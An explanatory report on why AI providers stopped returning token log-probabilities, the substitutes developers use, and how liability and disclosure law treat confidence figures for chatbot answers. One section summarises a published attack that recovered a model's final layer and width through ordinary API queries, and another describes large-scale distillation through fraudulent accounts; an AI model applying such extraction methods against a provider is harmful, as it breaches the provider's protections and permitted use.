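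Preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also returned logprobs on Vertex AI for a while, then stopped. The error message in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reads "Logprobs is not supported for this model." One user guessed that the models were moving from preview to full release.

In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a deliberate decision. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply called the change "WAI" ("working as intended") and added that Google no longer returns logprobs for "3.X models". It appears to come from Google's support staff, but it gives no reason and carries less weight than documentation would. The error message, which comes from Google's own software, supports the reply's main point.

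Another developer, LossFunctionary, noticed in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface had no setting for logprobs. A reply, written as "we", explained that Google had streamlined the interface by removing "candidates", the alternative answers that a developer could request, to leave a single best answer. This doesn't explain why that answer comes without probabilities.

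Anthropic seems never to have offered logprobs for Claude. In 2025, its guide for developers moving over from OpenAI's API listed logprobs among the settings that Claude's API ignores.

| Model | Logprobs for outside developers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Yes |
| OpenAI's reasoning models from o1-preview to GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off, according to users' tests |
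| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | With reasoning off, as OpenAI's guide implies |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | On and off |
| Gemini 3 and later 3.X models | No, after a period in preview |
| Claude | No, as of 2025 |
| Open-weight models | Yes, for every token in the vocabulary |

### Models that anyone can run

No company can withdraw the probabilities of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) uses a short program to read the probabilities that the small Chinese model Qwen3-1.7B assigns to the answers A, B, C, D and E. A person running the model could read the probabilities of all roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, whereas OpenAI's API returned at most 20 alternatives. Large open models need expensive hardware, but companies such as Together AI run them for customers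 and return the logprobs.

OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, including the two reasoning models that *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* examines. A reasoning model can therefore supply token probabilities at every step. The two companies can't object in principle to people seeing these probabilities, at least for models they have given away, so any wish to keep them private must concern the closed models that they charge for.

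### What logprobs gave away

The best evidence for secrecy as a motive is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues. They recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 using only ordinary API access. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its dimensions also revealed each model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. OpenAI had not published these widths, which were 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage.

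Carlini and colleagues also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model, but didn't publish the figure, at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the model's whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. They didn't obtain any training data or the other layers, which do nearly all the computation, so nobody could have used the stolen layer to run a copy of the model. A rival might still use a model's width as a clue to the model's size and therefore its running cost, which companies usually keep secret.

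OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, so concern for secrecy did affect what developers could get in this case. But the changes fell well short of removing logprobs. OpenAI later offered them for GPT-4o, which came out two months after the paper, and Google officially launched them more than a year later. The companies probably wouldn't have done so if they had thought the leak couldn't be prevented.

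The attack also doesn't explain OpenAI's current rule well. OpenAI allows logprobs for GPT-6 Luna only when reasoning is off. But the model presumably has the same final layer in both modes, so if logprobs exposed that layer, they would do so just as well with reasoning off. A newly discovered leak could have changed the companies' minds, but neither has mentioned one.

### Copying a model from its answers

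Preventing distillation, in which a rival trains a model to imitate another from its outputs, is a more plausible commercial motive for withholding the best models' logprobs. An ordinary answer reveals only the tokens the model picked, while logprobs also reveal the probabilities of alternatives. In OpenAI's television example, a rival would see only "show" in the text, but logprobs would reveal probabilities of 56% for "show" and 44% for "My". The rival would have to repeat the request about 2,500 times to estimate that split from text alone with a typical error of one percentage point.

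Training a model on another model's probabilities can be far more efficient than training it on the correct answers alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) demonstrated this on speech recognition. A model trained on all the data labelled 58.9% of short slices of speech correctly, while one trained on only 3% of the data managed 44.5%. A model trained on the first model's probabilities for the same 3% reached 57.0%.

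They had the complete set of probabilities, though, and a rival would learn less from a handful of alternatives per token. Withholding logprobs also makes imitation less efficient without preventing it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Claude's API didn't provide logprobs, so the text alone must have been worth collecting.

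*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, lists "competitive advantage" among the company's reasons for not showing users the model's raw reasoning. Returning token probabilities for that reasoning would have revealed it, because each probability comes with its token. But OpenAI could have withheld those and still returned the probabilities for the visible answer. Its statement makes a competitive motive for withholding the answer's probabilities plausible but doesn't confirm it.

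The models without logprobs are also the ones a company worried about imitation would choose to protect. Astra, OpenAI's most capable GPT-6 model at its launch, provides none, while the cheap Luna can. Google's 3.X models provide none, though the older 2.5 Flash still did when J_Kvt wrote. The restriction on Luna fits the same motive, because a rival would learn more from the better answers a model gives after reasoning. However, no company has said it withdrew logprobs to prevent distillation, and the same pattern also has a technical explanation.

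### The technical case

The probability of a reasoning model's final answer is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. OpenAI's tutorial recommends using token probabilities as confidence scores when classifying headlines, but a developer who did this with a reasoning model could accept wrong answers that had a probability of 99%. A company could reasonably remove such a misleading figure even if it had no secrets to protect.

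OpenAI's list of unsupported settings offers some evidence for a technical cause. When reasoning is on, OpenAI tells developers to remove not only the request for token probabilities but also temperature and top_p, which control how much randomness goes into picking each token. Changing the temperature reveals very little about the model's secrets, so secrecy would be a weak reason to remove that setting. All three settings concern how the software gets from probabilities to a chosen token. OpenAI may prefer to control this step itself when a model reasons, perhaps because it has tuned the step for long chains of reasoning.

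Providing logprobs also takes some work. For a 500-token answer with 20 alternatives per token, the company has to collect and send 10,000 extra probabilities. An outsider in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guesses that OpenAI had to run a separate calculation to keep developers from seeing its special tokens, the hidden markers that structure a conversation, and eventually gave up on the feature. Google may have set its early daily limit because logprobs were expensive to provide, or because it wanted to stop anyone from collecting them in bulk.

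The technical explanation is weaker for Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, and a developer in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* got logprobs from it through Vertex AI, so reasoning alone can't explain why Google stopped providing them for Gemini 3. Users of open-weight reasoning models can still read the probabilities and decide how useful they are.

OpenAI has come closest to giving the technical explanation. In both its error message and its guide, it ties the restriction to reasoning, but it doesn't explain why it imposed the restriction. Google has said only that it wanted a simpler interface. On this evidence, reasoning is the most likely explanation for most of OpenAI's restrictions, and preventing imitation is a plausible additional motive for restricting its best models. Google may have wanted to prevent imitation, reduce costs or just simplify its interface.

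### What developers use instead

Developers who lose access to token probabilities usually ask the model how confident it is instead. The blog post *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?* describes this as the most common method its author has seen. This method is easy to add, but the accuracy of stated confidence varies greatly between models.

Companies for which errors matter more can pay to have a model answer the same question several times. Box (2026), which stores and processes documents for businesses, gives each item it extracts a confidence score based on the consistency of several model responses. It calibrates the scores to approximate how often the items are correct, and customers can have items with low scores sent to a person. Another workaround is to run an open-weight model over the closed model's answer and read the open model's probability for each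 token. However, words with a low probability under the open model may not have had a low probability under the closed one.

Logprobs are also still available in speech transcription. Microsoft documents them as a way to judge confidence for several of OpenAI's GPT-4o transcription models. That access may be temporary, because OpenAI plans to shut down most of these models in its own API on February 26, 2027.

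The newest substitute is the decision model, which picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. OpenAI released a test version of its Decisions API, based on GPT-6 Luna, on October 6, 2026, and made it generally available on October 22. Developers can ask for the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). When Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, the API returned a probability of 0.0. Google followed on November 11 with a similar service, which Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, describe as "calibrated" and able to evaluate 1,000 questions in one pass.

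These services weaken the idea that AI companies don't want anyone to see probabilities. They also suit the companies better than logprobs do. A probability for one yes-or-no question helps a rival imitate the model much less than probabilities for five alternatives at every token, and the model doesn't write out any reasoning that could distort that probability.

A decision model's probability still isn't necessarily the chance that its answer is right. Tahir builds a simple version by blocking every token except the permitted answers, and warns that without further training, the probabilities probably reflect the model's confidence in the next token rather than in the answer's correctness. For example, if a model gives A 6%, B 2% and everything else 92%, permitting only A and B raises their probabilities to 75% and 25%. The model then appears fairly sure of A, even though it originally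 gave A only 6%.

Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six decision models on 100 records of an AI agent that handled apartment rentals. Each model estimated the probability that the agent had made an error, such as a failed booking. OpenAI's model was the best at separating failures from successes. But the usual cut-off of 50% can be badly wrong for a particular task. In their example, a model gives every failure a 40% probability of error and every success 10%. A cut-off of 30% would catch all the failures, while 50% would catch none. Finding the right cut-off requires records that people have already checked.

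A developer could still use a decision model to mark doubtful claims in a chatbot's answer, by sending the answer with its sources and asking whether the sources support each claim. OpenAI allows 400 questions per request. According to Willison, it charges 10 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a 6,000-token request would cost $0.0006. But the marks would reflect GPT-6 Luna's assessment of the answer rather than the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. If both models misread a source in the same way, the claim would stay unmarked.

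## Does liability law favour showing uncertainty or hiding it?

A company that measures its model's confidence in each answer creates a record that someone may later use against it. If the score was low and the company didn't show it, an injured user can argue that the company knew the answer was doubtful. If the score was high and the user saw it, the user can argue that the company vouched for a wrong answer. But a clear warning about a particular answer is a good defence in most lawsuits over that answer. No court appears to have ruled on a confidence score for an AI answer, whether shown to the user or only stored, so lawyers have to reason from cases about general warnings, links and advertised error rates.

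### The same figure as evidence and as defence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose every user follows a chatbot's advice on doses, and one wrong dose in 100 causes a $50,000 injury. An answer with a 40% chance of being right then has an expected harm of 0.6 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $300, while one with a 95% chance has an expected harm of $25. Telling the user to ask a pharmacist costs almost nothing, so the company should do it in both cases, but failing to do so looks much worse at 40%. Courts rarely have numbers this precise, but a stored confidence figure would give them one of these numbers.

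Failure to warn is a related claim, usually about products, that the maker didn't adequately warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. A stored figure of 40% is evidence that the company knew of the danger. The company would then have to explain why it showed only the notice that appears under every answer. In the United States, hiding a known danger can also lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish conscious disregard for other people's safety. Showing users the 40% would help the company defend itself against all three claims.

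High confidence figures carry the opposite risk, because a customer could claim that one was an express warranty (a factual promise about a product that becomes part of the sale) or a negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies). Strictly, "95%" means only that about 19 in 20 such answers are right. But one person Warren and colleagues interviewed thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, and a court may ask what an ordinary customer would have understood.

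In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other, so a company may have to hand over confidence figures it never showed users. Courts can also punish a company that deletes records after it could foresee a lawsuit. The legal risk of a low confidence figure therefore comes mainly from computing and storing it. A cautious legal department might prefer that engineers never measure confidence, or that they discard token probabilities as soon as the answer is finished. Either policy would also prevent the product from showing users a confidence figure, but no company appears to have given this legal risk as its reason for not showing one.

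Companies have less reason to worry that adding an uncertainty display now would count as admitting earlier fault. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a safety measure adopted after the injury to prove that the company was negligent or should have warned earlier.

### A journalist who knew better

The leading American ruling on a false chatbot answer, *Walters v. OpenAI*, is a defamation case, a claim over a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a firearms website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. It accurately summarized the passages he pasted in. When Riehl gave it a link to the full document, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried twice more, it produced a summary containing an invented accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host. Riehl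 didn't publish the accusation, and he knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about mistakes and Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomes the ruling because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

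The ruling gives companies a reason to print general warnings, which are easy to add. It is less clear whether it also gives them a reason to mark doubtful answers. If a fixed notice is enough to win, a confidence figure adds little protection and creates new evidence that a plaintiff could use. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, remarks that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if disclaimers alone could defeat them.

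However, the court also had evidence of warnings specific to this answer. In the same conversation, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't read the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. These warnings were much closer to an uncertainty display than to the notice at the bottom of the screen. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, so the case can't show whether the disclaimers, the specific warnings or his experience would have been enough alone.

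OpenAI also won because Walters couldn't prove fault. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make mistakes. The judge, Tracie Cason, answered that this argument would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. A future claimant could try to supply that evidence by pointing to a working confidence display that the company had left out.

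A company sued for leaving out a confidence measure could reply that no large chatbot has one. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI, as the biggest company, more or less sets the standard by which courts would judge it. But common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. A judge might see an available confidence measure in the same way, but it would have to work, and that wouldn't be easy to prove because the evidence on highlights and labels is mixed.

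### What counts as knowing?

The part of *Walters* most relevant to stored confidence figures concerns "actual malice". American public figures can win a defamation case only if the publisher knew that a statement was false or was aware that it probably was. OpenAI argued, in a passage quoted by AEI, that nobody at the company knew of the output before Riehl saw it. Walters relied on a broader kind of knowledge. His *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* cited a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that he trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else did.

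Cason required knowledge of the particular output. According to AEI, she ruled against Walters on this point because he hadn't shown that the company's staff had "any way of knowing" this answer was probably false. A confidence figure for each answer might provide a way of knowing. Altman's remark applies equally to every answer ChatGPT has given, whereas a well-calibrated figure of 40% means that the particular answer is probably false.

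OpenAI could still object that nobody had read the number. Actual malice depends on a state of mind, and no court appears to have decided whether a figure in a computer log counts as something the company's staff knew. The company could also argue that a low token probability may reflect only a choice of wording, so a log of such figures might prove nothing about the facts. A record of how often repeated answers agreed would be more damaging. A jury could easily understand a record showing that the model had accused Walters of embezzlement in two attempts out of ten and named someone else in the other eight.

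Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known and done, so the claimant doesn't need to prove what anyone was thinking. An unread log could therefore count against a company even if it doesn't prove actual malice. This makes the figures riskier for a company in a case about a private person or a physical injury than in one like Walters's.

According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be statements of fact. A displayed confidence score would affect this argument, because a reader who saw "40%" beside the accusation would probably agree with OpenAI, while one who saw "95%" would have good reason to treat the accusation as fact.

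*Walters* settles little beyond its own facts. The decision rested partly on Walters's concession that he had suffered no actual damage, and a county trial court doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *Defamation in the AI Era*, calls the grounds narrow and describes harder cases still pending, including some in which users didn't know that chatbots invent things or a company ignored repeated complaints. No later ruling appears to have decided whether a general warning is enough for users who don't know that chatbots invent things.

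### A customer who had no reason to doubt

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, because Air Canada did not give bereavement refunds after a trip. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

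In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

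The link didn't help Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another or know which part to believe. That is a bad sign for companies that rely mainly on links to protect them from liability for wrong answers. But a general chatbot links to other people's pages, and a court might expect someone who asks it about medicine to check more than someone who asks an airline about its own fares.

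The decision mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong, so the tribunal didn't have to consider whether one would have made Moffatt's trust unreasonable. Air Canada also lost a defence based on its contract terms because it didn't provide them. An airline that had displayed a warning and submitted its terms might have done better on both points.

If the chatbot had added "I'm only 40% sure of this", Moffatt would have had a reason to open the link before spending C$1,630.36 on flights, and would have found it harder to prove reasonable reliance. But the airline would have been admitting doubt about its own refund policy, which it could easily have checked. A business in that position would do better to use the confidence estimate internally and pass the question to an employee. Liability can therefore encourage a company to measure uncertainty without encouraging it to show users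 any. Autocomplete tools use uncertainty in a similar way when they withhold doubtful suggestions.

The cases involving Riehl and Moffatt came out differently largely because Riehl knew the chatbot was unreliable and Moffatt didn't. An uncertainty display would make ordinary users a little more aware of that unreliability, which is a legal advantage to the company that shows it.

### An error rate in an advertisement

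Companies can also face legal action over an advertised figure before anyone is hurt. Consumer-protection laws forbid misleading claims that are likely to influence buyers, usually whether or not the seller meant to mislead. In September 2024, Texas used such a law against Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records and was in use at at least four large Texas hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a figure for severe hallucinations.

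A rate below 0.001% means fewer than one error in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so if the rate applied to whole summaries, it would imply fewer than about 54 such errors among 5.4 million. The claim is hard to test, because someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding an error to be 95% sure that the true rate is that low.

*The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that Texas considered the figure "likely inaccurate". The settlement required Pieces to explain clearly what its accuracy figures meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces paid no civil penalty, although the law allowed up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024). Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed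 its rate was accurate, and no court ruled on the dispute.

The settlement leaves room for companies to show confidence figures, because Texas objected only to publishing a number that the company couldn't explain or support. A company could still read the case as a warning, since every confidence figure is a small accuracy claim that an attorney general can check. But ordinary confidence figures are much easier to support than a rate of one in 100,000. Checking 1,000 answers that a product had labelled 95% would establish their true accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points.

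However, the check would have to cover the subjects people ask about. In the earlier example of a recalibrated chatbot, the 75% label was right overall but far too high for answers about drug doses. A clinic that bought the product because of that label could fairly complain that the label was misleading.

### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a parallel argument that the company falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also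 accuse OpenAI of not adequately disclosing risks it knew about.

Under OpenAI's terms of use, people should not treat ChatGPT as their only source of facts. If the states' argument succeeds, such a notice couldn't cancel out marketing that gives the opposite impression. Iowa goes further in its petition and faults OpenAI for failing to provide proper warnings. It cites the parents of a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly advised that a combination of drugs was safe, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*.

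Florida had already sued in June, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as reliable while knowing it was unsafe. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). California sued in November over deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

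OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for children and saying it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. The reports on these suits don't describe any state objecting to the lack of confidence figures, and the cases focus more on child safety than on reliability. But the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties, and those changes could include clearer warnings about doubtful answers.

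The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, is at an earlier stage. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about possible violations of consumer-protection law, but it hasn't publicly accused either company of making a false claim about reliability.

These cases put some pressure on companies to be candid. A company can narrow the gap between its marketing and its product by showing which answers are doubtful, but it is cheaper to stop calling the product reliable.

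### European law from December 9, 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A model already on the market by that date stays under the 1985 rules unless the company changes it substantially.

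The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. A patient injured by a wrong dose might be able to use it, but Walters and Moffatt could not have, because it doesn't cover a damaged reputation or a purely financial loss.

Such a patient would have to show that the answer was a defect in a product and not just bad information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself produces the wrong number, but no court has decided whether that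 difference is enough to make the answer a product defect.

The rules on evidence matter most for confidence figures. Once claimants have presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, but it can still order the company to disclose them. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

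Suppose a patient in Lyon has a hospital report and a screenshot of an AI product giving a wrong dose. A court could order the company to produce the confidence figure it logged for that answer and the product's accuracy on similar questions. Injured people in many European countries have had much weaker rights to demand such records than Americans, so hiding the figure was safer for companies in Europe than it will be now.

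A company can't disclose a figure it never recorded, and the directive doesn't itself tell companies to log confidence. But a court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely and would find it excessively difficult to prove because the technology is so complex. A company with no records would then have little evidence to rebut the presumption. Breaking a mandatory safety rule also creates a presumption of defect, which would matter if a law required companies to disclose accuracy.

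Warnings protect companies less under the directive than they did in *Walters*. Courts must consider how a company presents a product, which would include a confidence display. But the preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies can't exclude their liability in their terms of use. A displayed confidence of 40% might still reduce the compensation if the patient was careless to ignore it.

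### One wrong dose

Suppose a real patient follows the chatbot's wrong answer from Warren's experiment, takes five times the correct starting dose of labetalol, then faints and breaks a hip. The chatbot carries the usual general warning.

| What the company did | Patient's best argument | Company's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no figure and stored none | A careful company would have measured its doubt | It warned about mistakes and couldn't know this answer was wrong |
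| Showed no figure but stored 40% | It had reason to think the answer was wrong and kept quiet | Nobody read the figure, and it warned about mistakes |
| Showed 40% | It should have withheld a dose that was probably wrong | The patient ignored a specific warning |
| Showed 95% | The figure encouraged the patient to trust the answer | The figure admitted a 5% chance of error |

If the company showed no figure, the case depends largely on whether its general warning was adequate. *Walters* helps the company, but this patient may know far less about chatbots than Riehl did. In a similar case, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice that he says discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical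 advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

A stored confidence score of 40% would make the company's position considerably worse, because its records would be evidence that the answer was more likely wrong than right. This is probably the worst of the four cases for the company, because it recorded the doubt but gave no specific warning about it.

Showing the 40% would help the company a good deal, because a jury could put more of the blame on the patient. Most US states reduce an injured person's compensation by that person's share of the blame, and many award nothing if the share is more than half. If a jury valued the injury at $100,000 and put 40% of the blame on the patient, the company would pay $60,000. At 60%, it would pay $40,000 in some states and nothing in others. The patient could still argue that the chatbot shouldn't have given a number that was probably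 wrong. Under American product law, a warning doesn't always excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have removed, and the chatbot could have told the patient to check the label on the box. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product under this law.

The 95% figure is the patient's strongest evidence that relying on the answer was reasonable. The company's defence is that one answer in 20 will be wrong even if the figure is accurate, so a single mistake doesn't prove the figure was inaccurate. The strength of that defence would depend on the company's own records. If 950 of the last 1,000 dose answers labelled 95% were right, the figure was accurate. If only 800 were right, the real risk of error was four times what the patient was shown, and the general warning underneath would do little to correct that impression.

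A company therefore has a legal reason to show its low confidence figures if they are well calibrated, and to show no figures if they are inflated. In either case, it could reduce the danger of a misleading 95% confidence figure by flagging doubtful claims and putting no number on the rest. But several of the programmers who used Vasconcelos's highlights assumed that unmarked code was fine, and a patient given a wrong dose without a flag could tell a court that they had made the same assumption.

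## Which laws and proposals would require companies to disclose uncertainty?

Courts usually decide what a company should have told its users only after someone gets hurt. Legislators and regulators can decide in advance, and their rules and bills for AI ask for four levels of disclosure:

- a notice that the user is dealing with an AI
- a general warning that the AI can be wrong
- accuracy figures for the system as a whole
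- a confidence figure or label for each output

The European Union's AI Act requires notices and, for some systems, accuracy figures. A US federal rule has required accuracy figures for prediction tools in health records, but the government is repealing that requirement. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring general warnings, but the governor vetoed it in November 2026. No binding rule appears to require a general chatbot to show how confident it is in a particular answer.

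| Rule | What it requires | Who gets the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice of AI | Anyone who deals with the AI | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| New York bill A3411-B | General warning | Every user | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy figures for high-risk systems | The organization that uses the system | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
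| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Help with interpreting outputs of high-risk systems | Staff who oversee the system | Same dates |
| US health-record rule | Accuracy and fairness figures for predictive tools | Selected users, such as hospital staff | Repeal final, not yet in effect |

### A notice that it's an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems, called providers, to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small firms, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

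The stated aims of the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* include helping people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". A notice telling people that they are using AI can do that only very roughly. It might persuade someone to trust a chatbot less than a pharmacist, but the notice is the same whether the chatbot gives the right dose or the wrong one. A provider can comply with Article 50 of the AI Act without mentioning that its AI makes mistakes.

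### New York's general warning

In 2024, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York state lawmakers. Two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kirsten Gonzalez, responded with a bill to require AI accuracy warnings (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The legislature passed it almost unanimously. The final vote was on March 9, 2026, according to *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

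The sponsors weakened the bill's wording during revision. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) includes the original version, which required a warning to "consistently apprise" users that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), required only a clear and conspicuous notice on the user interface that outputs "may be inaccurate".

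The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, and every user who didn't get the notice counted as a separate violation. A service that failed to show the notice to 10,000 users could have owed up to $10 million. The duty fell on any "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system. According to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, this would include businesses that build another company's model into their own product.

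Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. She objected that it treated all generative AI alike, including systems that produce art or fiction, and might violate constitutional free speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor about it. Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise with the governor's office in 2027.

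The bill would have changed little for most chatbot users. Campbell notes that ChatGPT already displays such a warning, while Grok, the chatbot on X, has one only in its terms of service. The industry was therefore opposing a requirement that some of its largest members already met voluntarily. The trade groups' published objections concern vague wording, penalties and free speech rather than lost customers. This is weak evidence about their motives, because they would be unlikely to admit a fear of losing customers in a lobbying letter. Since a one-line notice couldn't become law in New York, a requirement to show a confidence level with every answer would probably face much stiffer opposition.

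### Accuracy figures under the AI Act

The AI Act requires much more of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance on particular groups of people (European Commission, official text as amended in July 2026).

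The instructions go to the deployer, the organization that uses the system. For example, an employer that buys software to screen job applications might read in the instructions that it matched experienced recruiters' decisions on 92% of 5,000 test applications, and did worse on people changing careers. Articles 13 and 15 don't require anyone to pass these figures on to the applicants.

Even the employer might learn less from the 92% than it seems. If 80 of every 100 applicants are unsuitable, a program that rejected everybody would be 80% accurate. Somebody has to choose which errors to count, how to balance them, whose applications to test on and what score is good enough, and the Act leaves most of these choices open. The think tank CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to the Act's breadth,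 since the same articles have to work for very different technologies and uses. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods but doesn't have to impose any.

Article 14, on human oversight, is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing confidence in a particular output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine automatically or too much.

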